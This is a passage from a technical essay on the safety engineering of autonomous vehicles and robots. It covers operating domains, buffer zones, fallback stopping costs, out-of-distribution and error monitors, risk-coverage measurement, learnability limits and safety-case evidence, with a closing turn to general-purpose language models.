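The danger of a fallback that ends in a stop depends on where the car stops. *Smart motorways stocktake* (2024), published by National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, covers ordinary traffic between 2018 and 2022. Collisions involving a stopped vehicle killed or seriously injured 0.10 people per hundred million vehicle miles on conventional motorways, which have a hard shoulder, and 0.19 on motorways where traffic permanently uses every lane.

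Stopping on a hard shoulder also carries risk. Of 407 motorway deaths, 23 involved a vehicle entering, leaving or standing on a hard shoulder, and none occurred in the separate emergency areas. A car that can reach an emergency area therefore has a better minimal risk condition than one that stops on the hard shoulder.

Across all collisions, the two kinds of motorway had almost the same rate of deaths and serious injuries, because only about 4% of collisions on the network involved a stopped vehicle. But that share depends on how often human drivers stop, and an autonomous fleet that stopped at every false alarm could raise it considerably.

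Stopped cars also obstruct other people. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that the US regulator has taken action over driverless cars that impede emergency services. A CNN investigation found similar disruption, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), although Waymo's data show that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In one case, a driver spent 50 minutes stuck behind two robotaxis at a junction, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*.

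### Alarms that operators ignore

A detector that flags 360 normal frames an hour would overwhelm anyone who had to check them, but even a much better one can wear out its operators. Suppose a remote operator receives one false alarm an hour, and a real danger occurs once in 1,000 hours. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms are then false. If each takes two minutes to check, the operator spends about 33 hours checking alarms for every real danger. Alarm fatigue develops because an operator who dismisses every alarm will almost always be right.

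A more sensitive detector can therefore make the whole system less safe. In an invented example, one detector catches 95% of dangers but gives so many false alarms that operators respond properly to only half of its alarms. Another catches 80%, and operators respond properly to 90% of its alarms. Operators then respond properly to 47.5% of dangers with the first detector and 72% with the second. Engineers who choose a threshold from the detector's results alone would miss this difference.

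### Testing the buffer zone

Engineers also have to collect data and run tests for the buffer zone, where the machine earns little or nothing. The delivery robot's ODD ends at 4 millimetres of rain an hour and its buffer zone at 6, so its engineers have to test a 50% wider range of rainfall. If they extend wind and slope by the same proportion, the number of combinations grows by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. At the same density of testing, 70% of the tests would cover conditions outside the ODD.

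Developers need fewer tests if they shrink the operational design domain (ODD). *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) models this as a reduction factor, with an illustrative case in which fair weather and moderate speeds make up 30% of traffic scenarios. A system restricted to those conditions would not serve customers in the other 70%.

Testing can also be more selective. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a simulation study of a system that detects runways. Random sampling found failures in 0.6% of cases, while a search aimed at likely failures found them in 57.2%. Engineers could concentrate such a search on the outer edge of a buffer zone.

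### When to intervene

Engineers can weigh these costs against the cost of a failure. Suppose that a system will fail with probability p if it carries on. A needless intervention costs C_f and a missed one costs C_m, while a correct decision adds no cost. If the system intervenes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f, because the intervention is needless whenever no failure was coming. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × C_m. Intervening is cheaper when:

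p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

This rearranges to:

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a needless stop costs the delivery robot's owner €10 for a late parcel and a missed danger costs €9,990, the robot should stop whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.1%. A 50% threshold would make sense only if a late parcel cost as much as a collision. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) shows the same effect in simulations, where a classifier that could decline to decide made fewer decisions, and got a larger share of them right, as the penalty for errors rose.

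So far we have assumed that a justified stop incurs no loss, which is unrealistic for a car on a motorway. Let K be the loss from stopping, including the risk of a crash, and M the loss from the failure that a stop would prevent. A needless stop incurs a loss of K, while a missed stop incurs M − K, because the car suffers the failure but avoids the loss from stopping. These add up to M, so the threshold becomes K / M.

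Suppose that a failure while the car keeps driving would cost €1 million (M), a crash caused by stopping would cost the same, and the delay from stopping would cost €20. If stopping on a hard shoulder carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, the expected cost of stopping (K) is €120, and the car should stop if the chance of failure exceeds 0.012%. If stopping in a live lane carries a 1 in 100 risk, K is €10,020 and the threshold rises to about 1%. At a failure probability of 0.5%, the car should therefore stop if it can use a hard shoulder, but carry on if it can only stop in a live lane.

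Usually it can also slow down. Suppose that this costs €50 and removes 80% of the risk of failure. The expected costs are then:

| Chance of failure | Carry on | Slow down | Stop in live lane | Stop on hard shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | €10 | €52 | €10,020 | €120 |
| 0.5% | €5,000 | €1,050 | €10,020 | €120 |
| 10% | €100,000 | €20,050 | €10,020 | €120 |

Where there is no hard shoulder, slowing down is the best choice for failure probabilities from about 0.006% to 5%. In this range, carrying on is too risky and stopping is worse than slowing down. Reduced operation is valuable because the range is wide.

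The rule depends on good estimates of p and of the costs. Developers have to estimate p from how often the system failed at similar OOD scores, because the score itself is not a probability of failure. Doing this accurately enough for a threshold of 0.1% takes thousands of labelled examples. The costs are also open to dispute. If a company counts a late parcel but not an ambulance stuck behind its stopped vehicle, its C_f will be too low and its vehicles will stop too readily.

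### Measuring what is given up

A risk-coverage curve shows how much service a system gives up for each reduction in errors. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Engineers rank the inputs by a score such as softmax confidence, then plot selective risk against coverage as they lower the threshold for acceptance.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this trade-off for a classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The target was an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images, and the threshold came from a separate set of 1,000 labelled images. The score was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads them over many classes. From the published rates, the results work out as follows:

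| | Images | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| Accepted | 8,482 | 174 | 2.05% |
| Rejected | 1,518 | 534 | 35% |

The classifier would have been right about 984 of the rejected images, so the rejections lost 1.8 correct answers for every error they prevented. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That ratio is an average, though. The last images to be rejected are usually less doubtful than the first, so tightening the threshold further would lose more correct answers per error prevented.

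The observed error rate is well below the 5% target because Gogulapati required statistical evidence that the true rate met it, corrected for testing 315 rules at once. Even a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 171 calibration images to pass this test. With only 250 images available, a score based on distances between features could not pass. A shortage of data can therefore reduce service even if the classifier is good enough.

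The area under the curve, which researchers often report, can mislead. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have a favourable area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet be worse at the 80% the operator uses. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes selective risk from generalised risk, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs. In Gogulapati's test, the generalised risk was 1.74%.

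The test also used only familiar images, so it does not show what coverage would be in fog. For a robot, coverage should be measured in hours of service, because one rejected frame may stop the robot for several minutes.

### Allowances that stack up

Margins can also grow because several teams each add their own. Suppose tests show that the delivery robot is safe in up to 6 millimetres of rain an hour. The test team takes off 20% for unusual streets, the sensor team takes 20% off the remainder for gauge error, and the software team does the same for delays. The operations manager then takes off another 20% to be safe. The limit is now 6 × 0.8⁴, or about 2.5 millimetres an hour, well below the approved limit of 4.

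Each cut is modest, but together they remove 59% of the range. If the four uncertainties were independent and each justified a 20% allowance, taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a combined allowance of 40% and a limit of 3.6 millimetres. The manager's allowance may only repeat what the other teams' allowances already cover. The teams could spot such duplication if they kept a shared list that tied every allowance to a named uncertainty.

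Combining worst-case assumptions about physical conditions also produces large safety margins. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. In good conditions the rear car needs a gap of 40.5 metres. If it may be on ice while the car in front can stop almost instantly, it needs 727.2 metres, a gap few people would accept on a dry summer day. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,980 cars an hour at the shorter distance and 123 at the longer one.

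### Recovering service

Koopman and colleagues would avoid such gaps by calculating the worst case separately for each micro-ODD. If 99% of driving is in the good conditions and 1% in the worst, the average gap is about 47 metres, whereas a single rule for the whole ODD would require 727 metres everywhere.

Koopman's patent application, *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness While Ensuring the Safety of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), describes how to divide an ODD into micro-ODDs. Engineers start with a common situation, such as driving at 55 mph on an interstate in good weather. They gradually widen this region to include slight slopes, poorer visibility and other speeds, and recalculate the safety envelope, the limits that keep the car safe at the worst point of the region. They stop when widening the region worsens performance by more than a chosen amount, such as 1% in following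 distance. They then repeat the process for less common situations and cover whatever is left with one very cautious micro-ODD.

Transitions between micro-ODDs are harder. In one of Koopman's examples, the required gap grows from 50 to 100 metres over five seconds. If the gap is exactly 50 metres at the start and the car in front keeps a steady speed, the rear car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more to fall back in time. That may be impossible if snow is the reason for the change. A car should therefore start to widen the gap before it reaches the new conditions, for example when the temperature drops near a bridge.

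The safety proof for a micro-ODD also holds only if the car has chosen the right one. A car that mistakes ice for dry road will leave a gap hundreds of metres too short behind the vehicle ahead. Better sensors allow the ODD to be divided more finely, and they also narrow the margins directly by reducing measurement error and delay. Correcting a pessimistic assumption can narrow them at lower cost. The tilt-wing operator in Saxony, for example, justified smaller margins because its aircraft could turn more tightly than assumed.

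Another option is to let a remote driver handle conditions that the automated system cannot. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that the two complement each other, because people cope better with temporary changes such as roadworks, and the onboard system does not depend on a network. The combined domain is larger, but it has gaps wherever the network is weak.

Wider training data can extend what the model can handle. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a tool that alters the movements of other road users to make a driving system perform as badly as possible. The altered scenarios raised collisions by 376%, and retraining on them then reduced the collision rate to 17.7%. That is still high, though the scenarios are much harsher than normal traffic. Developers also have to test the retrained model before they enlarge the ODD.

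### Erosion of the buffer zone

Operators can also regain lost service by operating in the buffer zone, which may gradually eliminate it. Dietterich draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a control problem in which managers, regulators and engineers have to keep a system safe despite disturbances such as budget cuts. Systems tend to drift towards the edges of safety. Dietterich adds that optimising a design for cost or weight pushes it towards the edge of what is feasible.

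By this argument, the delivery robot's dispatchers would notice that it copes well with 5 millimetres of rain an hour and start to send it out when heavier rain is expected. After a few months without an accident, the company would promise customers deliveries in such weather. Somebody would then move the declared boundary to 5 millimetres without extending the tests beyond 6, which would remove half of the buffer zone.

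An accident-free record in the buffer zone is weak evidence for moving the boundary outward. After 200 hours there without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about one per 67 hours, at 95% confidence. Moving the boundary is reasonable only if new tests support it and establish a new buffer zone further out.

This argument depends on operators gaining something from the buffer zone. If the robot accepts no new orders above 4 millimetres and heads for shelter, dispatchers have little reason to send it there. They have much more reason to do so if reduced operation still earns most of the normal income. Leveson describes a general tendency, and Dietterich does not measure how often or how quickly a buffer zone erodes.

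The company could log and limit the time its robots spend in the buffer zone. Dietterich similarly recommends sensors that detect when a system enters its safety margins, and treats counts of anomalies and near misses as early warnings. Suppose each robot normally spends 20 minutes a month in the buffer zone and the limit is 60. If the dispatchers' new habit raises the figure to 50, the company can see the buffer eroding before any robot exceeds the limit.

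If the company moves the buffer zone's boundary from 4 to 5 millimetres of rain, such a log will show less time in the zone even though the robots are working in heavier rain than before. The company should therefore log the rainfall itself and compare it with the tested limit of 6 millimetres. The log can also miss dangers that other people avert. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car, and the car records no problem because it kept the required 2 metres away. Koopman's patent application suggests deferring alerts for minor violations while the car changes micro-ODD. This would spare operators some nuisance alarms, but the violations should still be logged.

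A robot that stopped as soon as its 60 minutes ran out might stop in the middle of a street, so the time limit should apply to dispatchers' decisions about new trips. Somebody outside the dispatch team also has to be able to enforce it, since a manager who needs the extra deliveries can raise the limit as easily as the boundary. With those conditions, logging can probably keep a boundary that the robot can measure, such as maximum rainfall, from gradually eroding. It protects less well against unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses, because they never enter the log.

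## Why the boundary and the detector are hard to verify

Before the delivery robot enters service, its developers have to show that it is safe throughout its ODD, recognises the boundary, and responds to unfamiliar inputs, but they can test only a tiny share of the conditions it may meet. They also have to decide what counts as a correct alarm from the OOD detector, which researchers disagree about.

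### How much tests can cover

Ten conditions with five levels each give 9,765,625 combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take more than 18 years. Engineers can instead make sure that every pair of levels, such as heavy rain and high speed, occurs together in at least one test. There are 1,125 such pairs and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. However, a car that fails only when fog, darkness and high speed coincide could pass all of these tests.

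Random tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A system that passes 3,000 trials therefore has a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

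This is far too weak for many safety targets. Dietterich gives the example of a lorry on a freeway, with an acceptable risk of one death per 100 million hours. Showing that the lorry meets this target through test driving alone would take 300 million hours without a death, or 34 years of nonstop driving by a fleet of 1,000 lorries.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and as varied as real operation. Suppose a system always fails in one situation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 trials. It still has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. Random trials reveal even less about the boundary. If 1% of them fall close to it, only 30 test the system there, and passing all 30 puts an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate there.

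### Boundary tests, simulation and proof

Engineers can move more of their tests to the boundary. If they ran all 3,000 there, the upper bound on the failure rate in that region would fall from 10% to 0.1%. This helps only if they know where the boundary is and failures are concentrated near it. The tumour detector with a gap in its age range could pass every test at 40 and 85 and still fail at 55. The boundary can also have many corners to test. If each of ten conditions has a lower and an upper limit, there are 1,024 corners where every condition is at one of its limits.

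Simulation lets engineers run many tests cheaply, start testing before the system is finished, and create situations that would be rare or dangerous on a street. But a simulator is a model, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers to justify the claim that its results would match those in real operation. If a simulator draws falling rain but no drops on the camera lens, even three million successful runs don't test how the system performs with a wet lens. Developers can reduce this problem by connecting real components, such as the camera, to the simulation.

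A formal proof covers every case in a mathematical model of the system, but it relies on the model being accurate. For example, a proof that a drone always stops before a line assumes that the real drone can brake as hard as the modelled one. The engineers must also have expressed the safety requirement correctly in mathematics. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise developers to use proofs with caution and combine them with tests.

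Proofs are especially hard for vision systems, because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Dietterich proposes a check that does not need such a definition. For two neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂ and a network f, engineers look for the largest value of

|f(a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂) − (a·f(x₁) + (1 − a)·f(x₂))|

as a varies from 0 to 1. A small value means that the output changes steadily from one example to the other, with no unexpected spike between them. Existing methods for calculating this may be too slow for large networks, and the check covers only inputs that lie between training examples.

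### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong predictions. They call this task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs for which its output is correct. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have different scopes.

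One reason Guérin and colleagues give is that OOD is hard to define. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the photographs became OOD, but each prediction was either right or wrong. They also cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who found that new images almost never lie between training images in the mathematical sense, so the network must extrapolate even for ordinary test images. If so, Dietterich's check would also leave out most of the images a robot encounters.

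Even with a clear definition of "out-of-distribution", detecting unfamiliar inputs would differ from detecting the model's errors, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues took normal images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the normal images, and three contained normal images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing each pairing on two types of network gave 54 scenarios.

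The researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels, and counted how many wrong predictions it caught. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the wrong predictions. It caught a smaller share in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many correct predictions. A developer who reported a perfect OOD score would therefore make the system seem safer than it is.

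The 7% probably understates the problem, because the result depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy processes 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 images show new classes, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. A robot that rarely meets new objects is closer to the second case.

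OOD tests also gave a misleading ranking of real monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Mahalanobis distance, softmax and energy, across the 54 scenarios. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall within the ranges found in training, caught the largest share of wrong predictions by a clear margin. It had no clear lead in catching OOD images, so an engineer who relied on the OOD results could have chosen a monitor that missed more errors.

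The researchers also improved Outside-the-Box by removing training images that the network misclassified. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these outliers had made the accepted ranges too wide. A simple version of the monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, averaged over all scenarios, and the share of alarms that were correct barely changed.

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, which looks for inputs the model gets wrong, is a better target for a safety monitor than out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but the monitor still needs to be tested on unfamiliar data. A monitor tested only on familiar errors may fail on something new, such as a flooded street. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including OOD images in OMS tests. Developers must also repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model, since its errors may change.

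### Three monitors on a runway approach

Three of the same researchers helped test both kinds of monitor together with an ODD monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes the monitors by the information they use. The ODD monitor checks operating conditions, the OOD monitor examines only the input, and the OMS monitor uses the model's internal features or output. Under this scheme, monitors based on softmax, energy or feature distances are OMS monitors, although most of the literature calls them OOD detectors.

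The task was to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD was a cone of approach positions between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with limits on the aircraft's angles. Of the 12,212 available training images, 64% met these limits. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest, then trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five others for validation.

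The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the cone. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges, as on the DLR drone, and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor used the same principle as Outside-the-Box and took its ranges only from correct detections.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, marked something else, or placed its box too inaccurately. Without monitors, the error rate was 20.2%. The published figures give the following rates:

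| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together prevented nearly half of the errors, a result Dario and colleagues emphasise, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have prevented 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. The ODD and OOD monitors alone were barely better than random rejection, while the OMS monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

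The ODD monitor is meant to prevent use of the detector in unapproved positions, even if the detector happens to be right there. Counting all of these correct refusals as lost service treats them as false alarms and makes the monitor's result look worse than it is.

Separately, the three monitors caught errors in 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of all images. Together they caught errors in 9.7%, and about a quarter of these errors triggered more than one monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude from this small overlap that the monitors complement one another. However, three monitors that rejected images independently, with the same individual success rates, would together have caught about 10.2%, so the small overlap is weak evidence that the monitors respond to different dangers.

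A further test gives better evidence that the two monitors differ. The researchers applied five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths, to all 2,212 images. Medium noise raised the network's error rate to 60%. The OOD monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The OMS monitor caught 6% of the errors. It relies on the network's calculations, so the noise may have disrupted both the network and the monitor.

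The OOD monitor could also be far too sensitive to a corruption or barely respond to it. Medium fog raised the error rate only from 20% to 26%, yet the monitor rejected 79% of the images. A medium blur that imitates frosted glass nearly doubled the error rate to 39%, but the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without corruption. Four simple image properties evidently do not capture everything that affects the network. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of service too high for safety-critical use, and their test used no real camera images.

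### From a safety goal to requirements on the detector

Neither experiment specifies how good a detector must be. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, try to derive this from a safety goal, namely that the system's error rate inside its ODD must stay below a fixed limit. The derivation has four requirements:

1. Every input that the detector accepts must lie inside the ODD.
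2. If the system reports that it is uncertain, this counts as a correct output.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate must be below the limit.
4. If the network is uncertain about an input, the detector must reject it.

Requirements 2 and 3 together keep the error rate below the limit, because the system is always either certain or uncertain. Requirements 1 and 4 apply to the detector, which must accept only inputs that are inside the ODD and about which the network is certain. Engineers can check these two conditions separately. They then need evidence that the network's error rate on the accepted inputs is low enough. In the runway test, that error rate would have been 17.7%.

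Cheng and colleagues identify three difficulties. One is that developers need natural data from outside the ODD to test requirement 1, and they won't have it if they record only permitted conditions. The researchers suggest that a company first sell the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, so that a fleet records all the conditions in which people drive, and introduce automated driving in a narrower ODD later.

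Requirement 4 needs an objective measure of certainty because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. Cheng and colleagues propose checking whether the prediction is correct and stays the same when small random changes alter the input. This works for labelled examples, but for a new kind of object, none of the network's labels is correct, and its wrong prediction may also stay the same when the input changes slightly.

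The ODD may also depend on something that is not visible in images. If a car is allowed to drive itself only in Munich, a detector is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city. Cheng and colleagues would therefore describe the domain by visible attributes, such as weather and types of pedestrian. Another solution is for an ODD monitor to check the city limit using a map and satellite positioning.

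A detector that rejected every image would satisfy requirements 1 and 4, so developers also need a limit on false alarms. Reporting uncertainty is a safe output only if the fallback is safe, so requirement 2 may not be met for a car that can stop only in a live motorway lane.

### Doubts about using a classifier as a detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can provide a reliable out-of-distribution (OOD) score at all. Such a classifier learns whatever features distinguish its classes from one another. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have the features it uses to recognise dogs.

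Li and colleagues object to using feature distances to detect unfamiliar images, because these can have nearly the same features as familiar ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

Softmax and similar scores measure how uncertain the network is about which label to choose, but it can also be uncertain about familiar images, such as a photograph of several objects that may have several correct labels. When Li and colleagues used such scores to separate familiar photographs of this kind from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Across 14 networks, scores of this kind missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

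The common remedies helped only partly. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. Adding an "unknown" class worked when the new objects resembled the examples in that class. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown examples recognised bottles and cans as unknown but struggled with hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar objects still exist.

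To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector could not do. Larger networks did better, but even with features from the largest model, trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect in a difficult test. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because their classifier could draw only flat boundaries and used only the features just before the output. A more flexible method, or one that also used earlier layers as Lee and colleagues did in 2018, might separate some of the remaining images.

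The other objections apply differently to a safety monitor. If the goal is to catch wrong predictions, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, an alarm on an ambiguous but familiar photograph may be useful, since the network is more likely to be wrong about it. A confident mistake on a new object is dangerous whether the goal is to catch wrong predictions or to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The criticism also applies less to models trained on many more classes than the task requires. Li and colleagues agree that such training generally helps, and Dietterich and Guyer's test with 80 extra classes also suggests that it does.

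Li and colleagues also ask developers to decide whether they want to detect a change or cope with it. A robot's vision system should ideally still work in rain slightly heavier than its operational design domain allows, because a buffer zone requires this. But if the features the vision system computes barely change with the rain, they are a poor basis for a rain alarm, and a rain gauge is better.

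### What learning theory rules out

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines what it would mean for a method to learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. The definition uses a set of possible detectors and a family of situations, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if a single method, in every situation in the family, gets ever closer to the best detector in the set as the number of familiar examples grows.

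If the family contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any set of two or more different detectors. The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose fog turns 10% of familiar images and 30% of unfamiliar ones into the same plain grey. Flagging grey images is better than accepting them only if more than a quarter of all inputs are unfamiliar. An algorithm trained only on familiar examples cannot estimate that share, however many examples it has, so it cannot determine which policy is better.

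Detection can be impossible even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for any set of candidate detectors that meets three conditions. For every input, the set contains a detector that would flag it. The set has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated its decision rules can be. There is also no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the set can accept.

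Detection can still be learned in several cases. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so the theorem has little practical use. More usefully, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so using a measure that needs no threshold does not avoid the problem.

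In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the set of detectors is simple enough and always contains a perfect one. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A learning method cannot identify which number to reject, however many in-distribution numbers it sees.

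They also show that detection is learnable if a gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The method accepts a new input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer with more examples. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Without such a limit, the method still works given enough examples, but no fixed number is enough for every case.

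A gap is plausible between street scenes and handwritten digits, but there is none at a declared boundary, where rain of 4.1 millimetres an hour looks almost exactly like rain of 4.0. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is also learnable without a fixed gap if the familiar examples thin out smoothly towards the edge, no faster than a known rate. Developers would have to justify that assumption for their own data. The number of examples needed can also be very large. Dividing the range of each of ten independent conditions into fifths, for instance, gives 9,765,625 combinations, each needing an example.

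Under these theorems, a developer can still build a useful detector for a particular robot, but familiar data alone cannot support the safety case. The safety case also needs either an argument about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones or a measurement, such as rainfall, that makes learning unnecessary.

### The weakest claim in the safety argument

SACE organises this evidence as a tree of claims. Claim G7 states that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context, and three claims support it:

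| Claim | What developers must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G7.1 | The system is aware when it is leaving its domain | A justified way of recognising the boundary, and an assessment of recognition failures |
| G7.2 | A strategy keeps the system sufficiently safe outside | An analysis of hazards outside the domain, a justification of the strategy, and tests of it |
| G7.3 | The system remains safe during every transition across the boundary | A model of the transitions and an assessment of their risks |

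G7.1 usually has the weakest evidence of these claims, although Hawkins and colleagues do not rank them. Engineers can deliberately trigger a fallback as often as they like and list the possible transitions between the four states, but they cannot list every way a machine might fail to notice that it has left its domain. In SACE's pattern, one assessment report supports both the claim that developers have identified the dangerous recognition failures and the claim that they have dealt with them, so the evidence for both will omit any failure that nobody thought of.

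In practice, the other two claims also depend on recognition, because a fallback is useless if nothing triggers it. Suppose a robot recognises 90% of exits, its fallback works 99% of the time, and the transition is safe 99% of the time. If these are independent, the robot handles 88% of exits safely. Raising the fallback's reliability to 99.9% increases that only to 89%, while raising recognition to 99% increases it to 97%.

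G7.1 is much stronger for a limit the machine can measure, such as altitude, than for one it has to infer from images. It also does not cover unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD, such as the rare European traffic sign. Those belong under SACE's separate claim about safety inside the domain.

SACE covers only work done before deployment, but developers can add evidence from operation, such as the near misses that Dietterich treats as early warnings of new kinds of failure. The fleet can record hard braking, entries into a safety margin and interventions by remote operators. Reviewers can then check whether the machine was outside its domain during each event and whether it raised an alarm in time. If it was outside and raised no alarm, it failed to recognise that it had left its domain, and developers can add that failure to the assessment for G7.1 and turn it into new tests.

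Near misses are a biased sample, however. Suppose the robot raises an alarm on 90% of exits from its domain. Because it slows down after an alarm, a near miss follows only 1% of those exits, compared with 10% of exits without an alarm. About 53% of near misses outside the domain will then have had no alarm, although the detector's miss rate is only 10%. This kind of bias overstates the miss rate, so a low share of near misses without an alarm is reassuring. If the robot had raised an alarm before all of 300 independent near misses, the miss rate would be at most about 1%.

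Developers also need to look for failures that went unnoticed. They can review a random sample of recordings without alarms to estimate how often the robot was outside its domain without detecting it. To find near misses, such as when a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, the software would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking. Dietterich points to Judea Pearl's theory of causality as a formal basis for this, but says the detection methods still have to be developed.

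Evidence collected with one version of the model becomes less relevant when the model changes. Developers can replay recorded near misses through the retrained version to check whether it recognises them, but they still have to collect new evidence in operation, because retraining may have introduced errors in situations the recordings do not cover.

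## General-purpose models and agents, which have no declared domain

The delivery robot's developers can write down where it may work, but it is much harder for a company to define the domain of a general-purpose language model, because people use it for tax questions, poems, code and advice about a rash. Dietterich observes that general-purpose AI has no defined ODD "except in narrow vertical applications", meaning products for one industry or task. The technology also changes so often that a description of what a system does and what harm it could cause may soon be out of date.

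### Why the boundary is hard to draw

The training distribution doesn't supply a clear boundary either. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and often don't disclose the contents. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, point out that such broad training makes the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar inputs less clear. The makers of a European traffic sign detector can check whether their images include Chinese signs, but a pharmacy chain that rents a language model has no way to check what the model's training data included about a rare drug interaction.

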